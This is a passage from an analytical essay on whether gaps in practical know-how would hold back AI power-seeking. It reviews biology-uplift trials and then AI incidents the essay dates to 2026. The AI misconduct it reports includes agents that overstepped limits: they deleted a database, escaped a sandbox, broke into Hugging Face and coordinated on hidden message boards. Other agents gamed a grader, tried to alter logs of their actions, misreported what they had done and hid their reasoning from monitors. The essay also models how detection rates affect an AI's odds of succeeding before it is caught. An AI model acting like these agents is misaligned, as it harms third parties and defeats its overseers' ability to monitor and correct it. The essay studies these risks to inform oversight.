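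Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may show how to keep cells free of contamination, or what healthy cells look like, better than text can. This fits Collins's finding that laser builders learned by seeing a working laser. During the trial, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

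The result surprised specialists as well. Experts and superforecasters surveyed before the results were known had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

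### Nine people who finished

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so chance could have changed the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The chance of detecting a tripling would have been 73%. They had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

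Assembling DNA was also a bottleneck. Only 12 people in the AI group managed it, so no more than 12 could have finished all three core tasks, however much AI helped them with the other two.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though the estimated probability that it helped is about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

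But it agrees with the more detailed records. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final step of assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI group completed it than of the group without AI. AI seems to have helped people get further before they failed, without clearly helping more of them finish. Getting further in the laboratory is of little use to someone who needs the finished product. But an AI that got further into a bid for power before failing could do more damage, even if it was no more likely to succeed.

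An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found weak evidence of a larger effect. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never done laboratory work to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five who had both OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With so few people, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about a quarter of the time.

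The results after a second attempt are harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that four people with AI and three without had succeeded by then, but they describe only one extra success in the group without AI, which would bring its total to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The pilot is more useful as evidence of how AI advice goes wrong. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could talk to volunteers and see their work, kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

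### Much better on a computer

AI made a far bigger difference when novices worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The adjusted share of correct answers was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

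Experts working without AI had been scored on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, experts 31%, and novices without AI 10%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, though, so these results do not mean that AI made the novices better biologists.

The novices used models from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so better models cannot explain the difference between the two studies. AI may mostly help people find and apply written knowledge, which would explain it. Novices with AI did better than the internet group on every set of problems but one, and for that set Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the internet group did not have to find it. But that comparison is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out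 part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

One way to reconcile these results is that AI can supply knowledge but not physical skill. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI takes this view in *Tacit Knowledge: The Missing Factor in AI Bio Risk Assessments*, arguing that laboratory work depends on muscle memory and trained senses, which people learn from a mentor.

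The DNA assembly task complicates this explanation. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work by hand. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so nearly four in five seemed to have failed at the manual work.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants ordered several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of these 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was 41%, about twice what it had seemed. The models often gave bad advice about the part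 done on a computer, which should have suited them best.

The 41% may overstate how often novices in general would succeed after making the right choices, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful with their hands. And 17 of the 29 still failed after choosing correctly, so practical skill must have mattered too. But ordinary errors by AI models were at least part of the barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

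OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces a test that covers part of what a new trial would measure. Models must interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including the failed experiments and unclear images that rarely appear in published papers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short. Even a perfect score would not show whether a beginner could act on the model's interpretation.

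Some researchers think the barrier was never very strong. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the policy research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments are wrong to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The preprint lists this first among the reasons such assessments underestimate the danger. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 for help recreating a virus and judged the guidance accurate.

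The bomb is weak evidence about biology, since Aum Shinrikyo also managed the chemistry but not the biology. We also can't infer much from one success about how many people tried and failed. The Active Site trial shows that a novice can be far from finishing an experiment even with a good adviser, although the models also gave its participants many bad answers.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) make the more limited argument that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They are SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. The Active Site trial partly supports them, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But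 participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which would be much harder for a secret group to do.

Novices did better than specialists expected at growing cells, but worse than expected at the whole sequence of tasks. The specialists misjudged where missing know-how would matter, even in a field they knew well. People who feel sure which political skills an AI would lack are probably overconfident, since nobody has run a comparable trial in politics.

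### When the AI does the work itself

In all these trials, the AI could affect the result only through a person. An AI seeking power could write messages, make offers and move money itself. The trials therefore look more reassuring about power-seeking than they should, because much of what a model can do is lost when a novice has to ask for it, understand it and carry it out. Righetti similarly argues in his METR post that a trial like Active Site's measures the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it together, so it may understate what the model could do in other hands.

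*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 journal article, shows how far people using a model can fall short of the model alone. Models tested alone on written medical cases identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. Members of the public using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without them.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in biology. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. OpenAI's GPT-5 has also done well at a task closer to the one most Active Site participants failed. OpenAI reports in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 devised changes that made a procedure for assembling and copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Improving a procedure is different from teaching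 a beginner to follow one, but a trial of beginners would not have revealed this ability.

However, an AI does not always do better without a human. On one set of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. A person working with an AI can catch some of its mistakes, such as mentioning a red button that a machine doesn't have. An AI acting alone has to catch its own mistakes, and one agent failed to do so when it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café.

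An AI would also need people for some parts of a bid for power. Suppose it has persuaded a minister's aide to sound out a wavering legislator over lunch. The AI can supply the arguments, but the aide has to choose the moment, and good arguments won't help if he brings up the vote in front of the wrong colleague. The models in the Active Site trial likewise depended on the people they advised. But the trial deliberately recruited novices, whereas an AI seeking power could look for an aide who was already good at politics. So a lack of know-how would protect people most where an AI had to work through inexperienced helpers, and least where it could act by email or recruit professionals.

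### Bodies and language

Laboratory skill is partly what Collins calls somatic. A researcher has to keep her hands steady and recognise sick cells by sight, and people rarely write down how they do either. Politicians also use their faces and voices, but they do much of their work by talking and writing. Language models have been trained on a huge number of speeches, letters, debates and negotiations, which are examples of people practising politics, whereas a laboratory manual only describes how to do laboratory work. The tutoring study showed that a model can learn more from records of experts at work than the experts can explain.

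Because of this difference, AI will probably learn political skill more easily than laboratory skill. The persuasion experiments support this, since AI beat champion debaters in writing at a time when it gave beginners in a laboratory only modest help.

The Active Site trial offers little reassurance about AI gaining political power, whichever explanation of the low success rate is right. If the participants failed because they lacked manual skill, an AI that works through language can avoid much of the problem. If they failed because the models gave them bad advice, better models will remove the problem. The trial would support the view that missing know-how would stop AI from gaining power only if it showed a barrier that applies to language and that better models cannot overcome, and it was not designed to test for one.

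Politics may pose a barrier of this kind because it depends on collective tacit knowledge, which matters much less in growing cells. An AI could succeed in every laboratory trial and still not know when an offer would seem like an insult, so laboratory success would not show that it was ready for politics either.

The popularity of YouTube also suggests that AI would lack practical know-how for longer in politics than in the laboratory. Laboratory beginners can watch videos of thousands of people demonstrating a technique, and an AI could learn from the same videos. Parliaments broadcast their debates, but videos of private bargaining, such as whips offering a legislator a promotion, are rarely posted.

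### Opponents who learn

Participants in the Active Site trial had unlimited attempts and usually found out what had gone wrong with their product, if not why. When they sent assembled DNA for checking, they got results within 24 hours. A laboratory can also repeat an experiment under nearly the same conditions. But a prime minister faces few confidence votes, and each attempt to bring her down changes the next one, because she may promote one rebel, expel another and learn whom to watch.

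Repeated attempts help a beginner much less if each failure alerts opponents. Suppose a beginner never improves and has a 20% chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, five of them give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). If each failure instead halves the chance of success on the next attempt, five attempts give only a 34% chance, and unlimited attempts about 35%. AI could escape this limit by improving faster than its opponents.

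Feedback from people can also be misleading. Dead cells are clear evidence that an experiment failed, but a legislator who has decided to vote against a plan may still promise to support it, and a plotter who believes him won't discover the mistake until the votes are counted. However, people often explain their objections. If a legislator says she opposes the plan only because of a hospital closure in her district, an AI learns the reason more directly than it could from any failed experiment.

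Because of this difference, AI's lack of know-how should last longer in politics than in the laboratory, at least for skills that an AI can practise only against alert opponents. The difference matters less for routine persuasion, where an AI can try again with someone who has never heard of it.

The standard for success is easier for AI to meet in seeking power than in laboratory work, though. A researcher who is better than all her colleagues still fails if her cells die, whereas someone seeking power only has to outdo the people in the way.

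These differences also affect how likely an AI is to act too early. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who said they were 100% sure of their answers were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. In a laboratory, a failed experiment ruins some cells but soon corrects that kind of overconfidence. A plotter surrounded by polite people could stay overconfident until the attempt itself, and so might an AI that had practised mainly on people with no reason to resist it.

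## Whether failed attempts would be noticed, and who would learn from them

An overconfident AI's failure warns people only if someone notices it and understands what the AI was trying to do. Cults and coups are a rough guide to how often that happens, but there are now cases involving AI as well. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers' systems repeatedly went beyond the authority people had given them. Most were trying to finish a task, and none tried to take over a country. But some gained access and resources that nobody meant them to have, so those cases are small examples of power-seeking.

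### A deleted database and a cancelled launch

Failures are easiest to notice when they hurt the person giving the AI instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Lemkin complained publicly, Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping customers' live databases separate from those its agents worked on. Most people took the deletion for a mistake, but keeping the agent away from live data would help even if it had been deliberate.

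OpenAI found a less obvious problem before it could affect customers. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company dropped the plan over concerns researchers raised during testing. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

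In its public explanation, OpenAI did not say whether the false account was a mistake or a lie. It said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In November the company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's cancellation of a launch over behaviour in tests is evidence against the fear that companies will ignore anything short of a disaster. But it came after two months of bad publicity about a much worse incident, so it is hard to know whether the company would have done the same in June. Outsiders also learned little they could use. A rival developer that wants to avoid the same fault needs to know what the model did and in which situations.

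### Signs that people saw and did not act on

The worse incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had put them in a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Each agent was meant to work alone. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and never intended to release, caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the problem to training runs two months before the break-in.

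| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in a shared software store, and reached the internet through it | An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this around 26 May |
| Late June | Gave themselves administrator access to the store | Staff investigated an alert, found the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Kept the store so busy that it stopped working | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the faults it had found, and restarted the tests |
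| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI followed up an alert and realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it but did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, the technology news site The Decoder reports.

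People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, and the second time they traced the activity to the right test. But in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance. Aum Shinrikyo's first failures went unnoticed because nobody was looking, whereas OpenAI's staff were monitoring for problems and in July treated what they found as a security fault to repair. After the repair, the agents were back online within about a day of the tests restarting.

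OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which an AI system reads agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company reached this conclusion when it already knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different.

### What the agents misjudged

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

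Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task without doing the task, and they could have handed that in. But they had concluded from the published paper about the test that an automatic marker would check how they got their answers. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up this check. The agents spent days trying to get round it, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked.

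This may be the best real example so far of missing know-how exposing an AI. The agents were very good at breaking into computers, but they did not know how the people running the test had set it up. The laser builders had similar trouble when they relied on published papers. If the agents had known how OpenAI graded the test, they would probably have cheated without being noticed, and the company might have recorded their high scores as genuine.

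But the example also suggests that such a gap may not last long. The agents lacked relational tacit knowledge, which anyone who had set up the test could have given them in one sentence. Any later model can now learn it by reading the published investigation.

People disagreed about whether the agents had made an error or acted on purpose. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. This fits Alan Woodward's view, quoted by Stokel-Walker, that they had cheated and not gone rogue. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026) adds that they seemed motivated mostly to fool the automatic marker, and only rarely to deceive humans.

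The agents therefore knowingly broke the rules to gain very little. Carlsmith's argument about instrumental convergence predicts something like this, because access and allies are useful even to a system that only wants to pass a test. The agents also worked together much better than the teams in the experiments described earlier. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and many of those agents passed on parts of the work.

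### Too many incidents to read

By September, the problem was the number of incidents. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an evaluator would consider a problem. Most were not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of an experiment in which the task was impossible without escaping.

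In a few more serious cases, OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online, broken into an Australian government website, and tried to hack other sites, including US government sites. OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed these episodes over a few days in late September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's review had been slower than it wanted. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

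If a person needs half an hour to read the record of one incident and decide what happened, reading 30,000 records would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Developers therefore have to use AI for most of the reading, as METR did, but METR warns that its AI readers were often unreliable. A serious early attempt could easily go unnoticed among thousands of incidents in which an agent merely looked up an answer it was supposed to work out.

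The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a framework for sorting the serious cases from the rest. It borrows from "indications and warning", a method intelligence analysts use to spot an attack in preparation. IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) predicts that people will lose control of AI gradually. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their wishes, and still seem normal most of the time. The paper says some of this behaviour already appears in products, where people often dismiss it as a "glitch".

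The framework has five levels of severity. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people could still reverse the situation. At Level 3, several warning signs appear together, but people can still intervene. At Level 4, they may be losing that ability because the system might be hiding what it does, causing real harm or working against the safety measures.

The Hugging Face incident is hard to place on this scale because it had most of the signs that IST lists for Level 4, including real harm and attempts at concealment, but people did reverse it. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI turned off the model. On 12 July, however, nobody at OpenAI could have said whether the situation was reversible, because nobody there knew about the break-in. The scale is probably most useful for incidents people already know about. It might have helped in June, when staff had found the message board and had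 to decide how much it mattered.

Outsiders may learn of fewer failed attempts in future. Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their best future models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026). The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, and others wanted them to stop training new models.

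Keeping a dangerous model away from the public would prevent some harm, but fewer people would be able to notice its failures. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal, and people at Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard about it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. The claims about unreleased models come from anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot check them, but there were many sources and they worked close to the problem.

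### What prompted the calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The break-in probably helped the letter get attention, but the letter addressed a broader worry about the speed of AI research.

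The link is clearer for the calls that company leaders made in September. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the leaders as also asking for stronger safety measures. According to Mills, the Hugging Face incident and later ones led them to make these calls and to ask for stronger federal and international regulation.

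By November, progress inside the companies seems to have been a bigger cause than any single incident. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It might also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape the rules in its own favour.

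This record supports Evan Hubinger's hope that a warning would change how AI developers behave. As Anthropic's alignment lead, he wrote in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Developers did pause training, cancel a launch and ask for rules that would also bind their rivals. But Amodei was still asking for such a law four months after the break-in, and an important part of the government suspected his motives. An incident that harms few people may convince engineers, but politicians could still treat it as a dispute between companies.

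### How the lesson travels

AI systems can also learn from a failure, and some ways of doing so are available to them long before people agree on what went wrong.

| What carries the lesson | Who learns | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-over files and logs | Later agents | On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access |
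| Shared notes or stored memory | Other copies | Hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery about Hugging Face within hours |
| Training rewards | The next version of the model | Training rewarded some agents for answers they had got by cheating, and cheating became more common |
| News and published reports | Any model trained on them | Later models can read what gave these agents away |
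| Forensics | Developers and victims | Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions |
| Retraining | Developers | OpenAI is adding rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour during training |
| Rules | Everyone they cover | OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes |

Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents at OpenAI that deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the marking worked. A plotting system that can share what it learns might also fail on purpose, because it may gain more from a low-stakes failure than from waiting. A group of copies might have many chances, unlike titotal's overconfident systems, which each had one.

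People also have some large advantages, including that they can turn a model off and study it for as long as they like. The agents tried to change the main records of what they had done, but METR and Redwood found no case where they succeeded. Notes are also easy to delete. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Lessons a model has learned in training are harder to remove. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped using the research model and the models derived from it.

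Organisations are slow to learn from each other's incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered that they were investigating the same attack only when they compared the stolen passwords and keys each had found. Outside investigators depend on the developer for access, and METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed OpenAI to remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it considered how its wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Developers that expect a harsh report may share fewer records, and lessons that could help the whole industry may then stay inside one company.

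A legislator who reads news reports about the break-in may support stricter rules, while a model trained on the same reports may learn which behaviour people noticed. The model might also learn that such behaviour is wrong, which is why OpenAI is adding more material about safe conduct to the early stages of training. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger.

The 2026 incidents probably taught AI systems very little political know-how, because the agents learned about software flaws and automatic markers and hardly anything about winning people over. A failed attempt to persuade someone leaves a witness. An aide who receives a strange request from an AI can report it, whereas a computer under attack can only set off an alarm that somebody may ignore. People might therefore notice clumsy politics sooner than clumsy hacking, provided the aide realises that the request is strange.

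### When the behaviour goes but the cause remains

Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by retraining the model, but as Carlsmith warned, this may only teach it to avoid the behaviour they can see. OpenAI tested something close to this in an experiment published in March 2025. Researchers trained a model to complete programming tasks and penalised it whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The plans largely disappeared from its reasoning but the model went on cheating, so anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

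The Hugging Face investigation relied on written reasoning of this kind. OpenAI found that the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the marker, and it now uses AI monitors to look for such statements. It is also adding training rewards that discourage misbehaviour. If those rewards depend on the same reasoning that the monitors read, training could gradually make the monitors less useful. The people who spoke to Axios said this evidence was already becoming less reliable, because the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it.

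Changing the instructions and software around a model can have a similar effect. When OpenAI ran the models with the setup its customers get, their tendency to break into systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold. But the models themselves had not changed, so a copy running without that setup could behave as before, and developers often run models that way in research.

The incident was also partly caused by persistence, which OpenAI wants in its models. Agents that work on a hard problem for days without giving up are valuable, and the research model had learned to do this very well. OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks from its test and reward honesty about failing, but it will probably not train its models to give up easily. Some future task will be impossible for a reason nobody foresaw, and a persistent agent may again look for another way to complete it.

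If a retrained model passes the test that exposed its bad behaviour, that is weak evidence that retraining removed the cause. A test in an unfamiliar setting gives better evidence, because a model that had learned to behave well only in the original setting would be more likely to misbehave in a new one. But models increasingly recognise tests, so even a new test may show only how they behave when they think someone is watching. It would be more convincing if people later checked records of the model's ordinary use and found that it had behaved well.

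### The chance of succeeding before being caught

A simple model shows how much an AI's chance of gaining power depends on whether people notice its failures. Suppose an AI, or a series of similar ones, keeps trying to gain power. Each attempt succeeds with chance *p*. If an attempt fails, people notice with chance *d*, which ends the attempts. If they miss it, the AI or a similar one tries again.

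Each attempt therefore ends the series in success with chance *p*, or in capture with chance (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise everything starts again from the same position, so only the balance between these two endings matters. The chance that success comes first is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and people catch 20% of failures, an AI that keeps trying succeeds before they catch it about 5% of the time. If they catch only 2% of failures, an equally skilled AI succeeds about 34% of the time. The success and detection rates here are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a serious bid for power.

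Now suppose the AI learns from failures that people miss, and that its chance of success doubles after each one until it reaches 100%.

| Share of failures that people catch | AI succeeds first, without learning | AI succeeds first, if its chance doubles after each missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 34% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

When people catch 20% of failures, learning raises the AI's chance of success from about 5% to about 34%, which is as bad as cutting the share they catch to 2%. When people catch 80%, learning makes hardly any difference, because the AI rarely gets to use what it has learned. Good detection is therefore most useful against an AI with a large know-how gap and a fast way to close it.

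Doubling is a strong assumption, and an AI might learn much more slowly from failures whose causes it cannot identify. It might also learn to hide better. People would then catch a smaller share of its failures as its skill rose, and the results would be worse than those in the table.

The model also assumes that catching an AI ends the series of attempts. If the developer retrains the system without removing the cause, another series can begin. Ten separate series, each with a 5% chance of ending in success, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Catching one developer's system also doesn't stop a similar system at another company.

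Noticing a failure helps only if somebody then stops the attempts. If people notice 20% of failures but act effectively on only one in ten of those, they stop the AI after just 2% of failures, and its chance of succeeding before it is stopped rises back to 34%, even if it learns nothing. At OpenAI, people noticed the agents three times before the break-in, and each time the agents carried on or soon started again.
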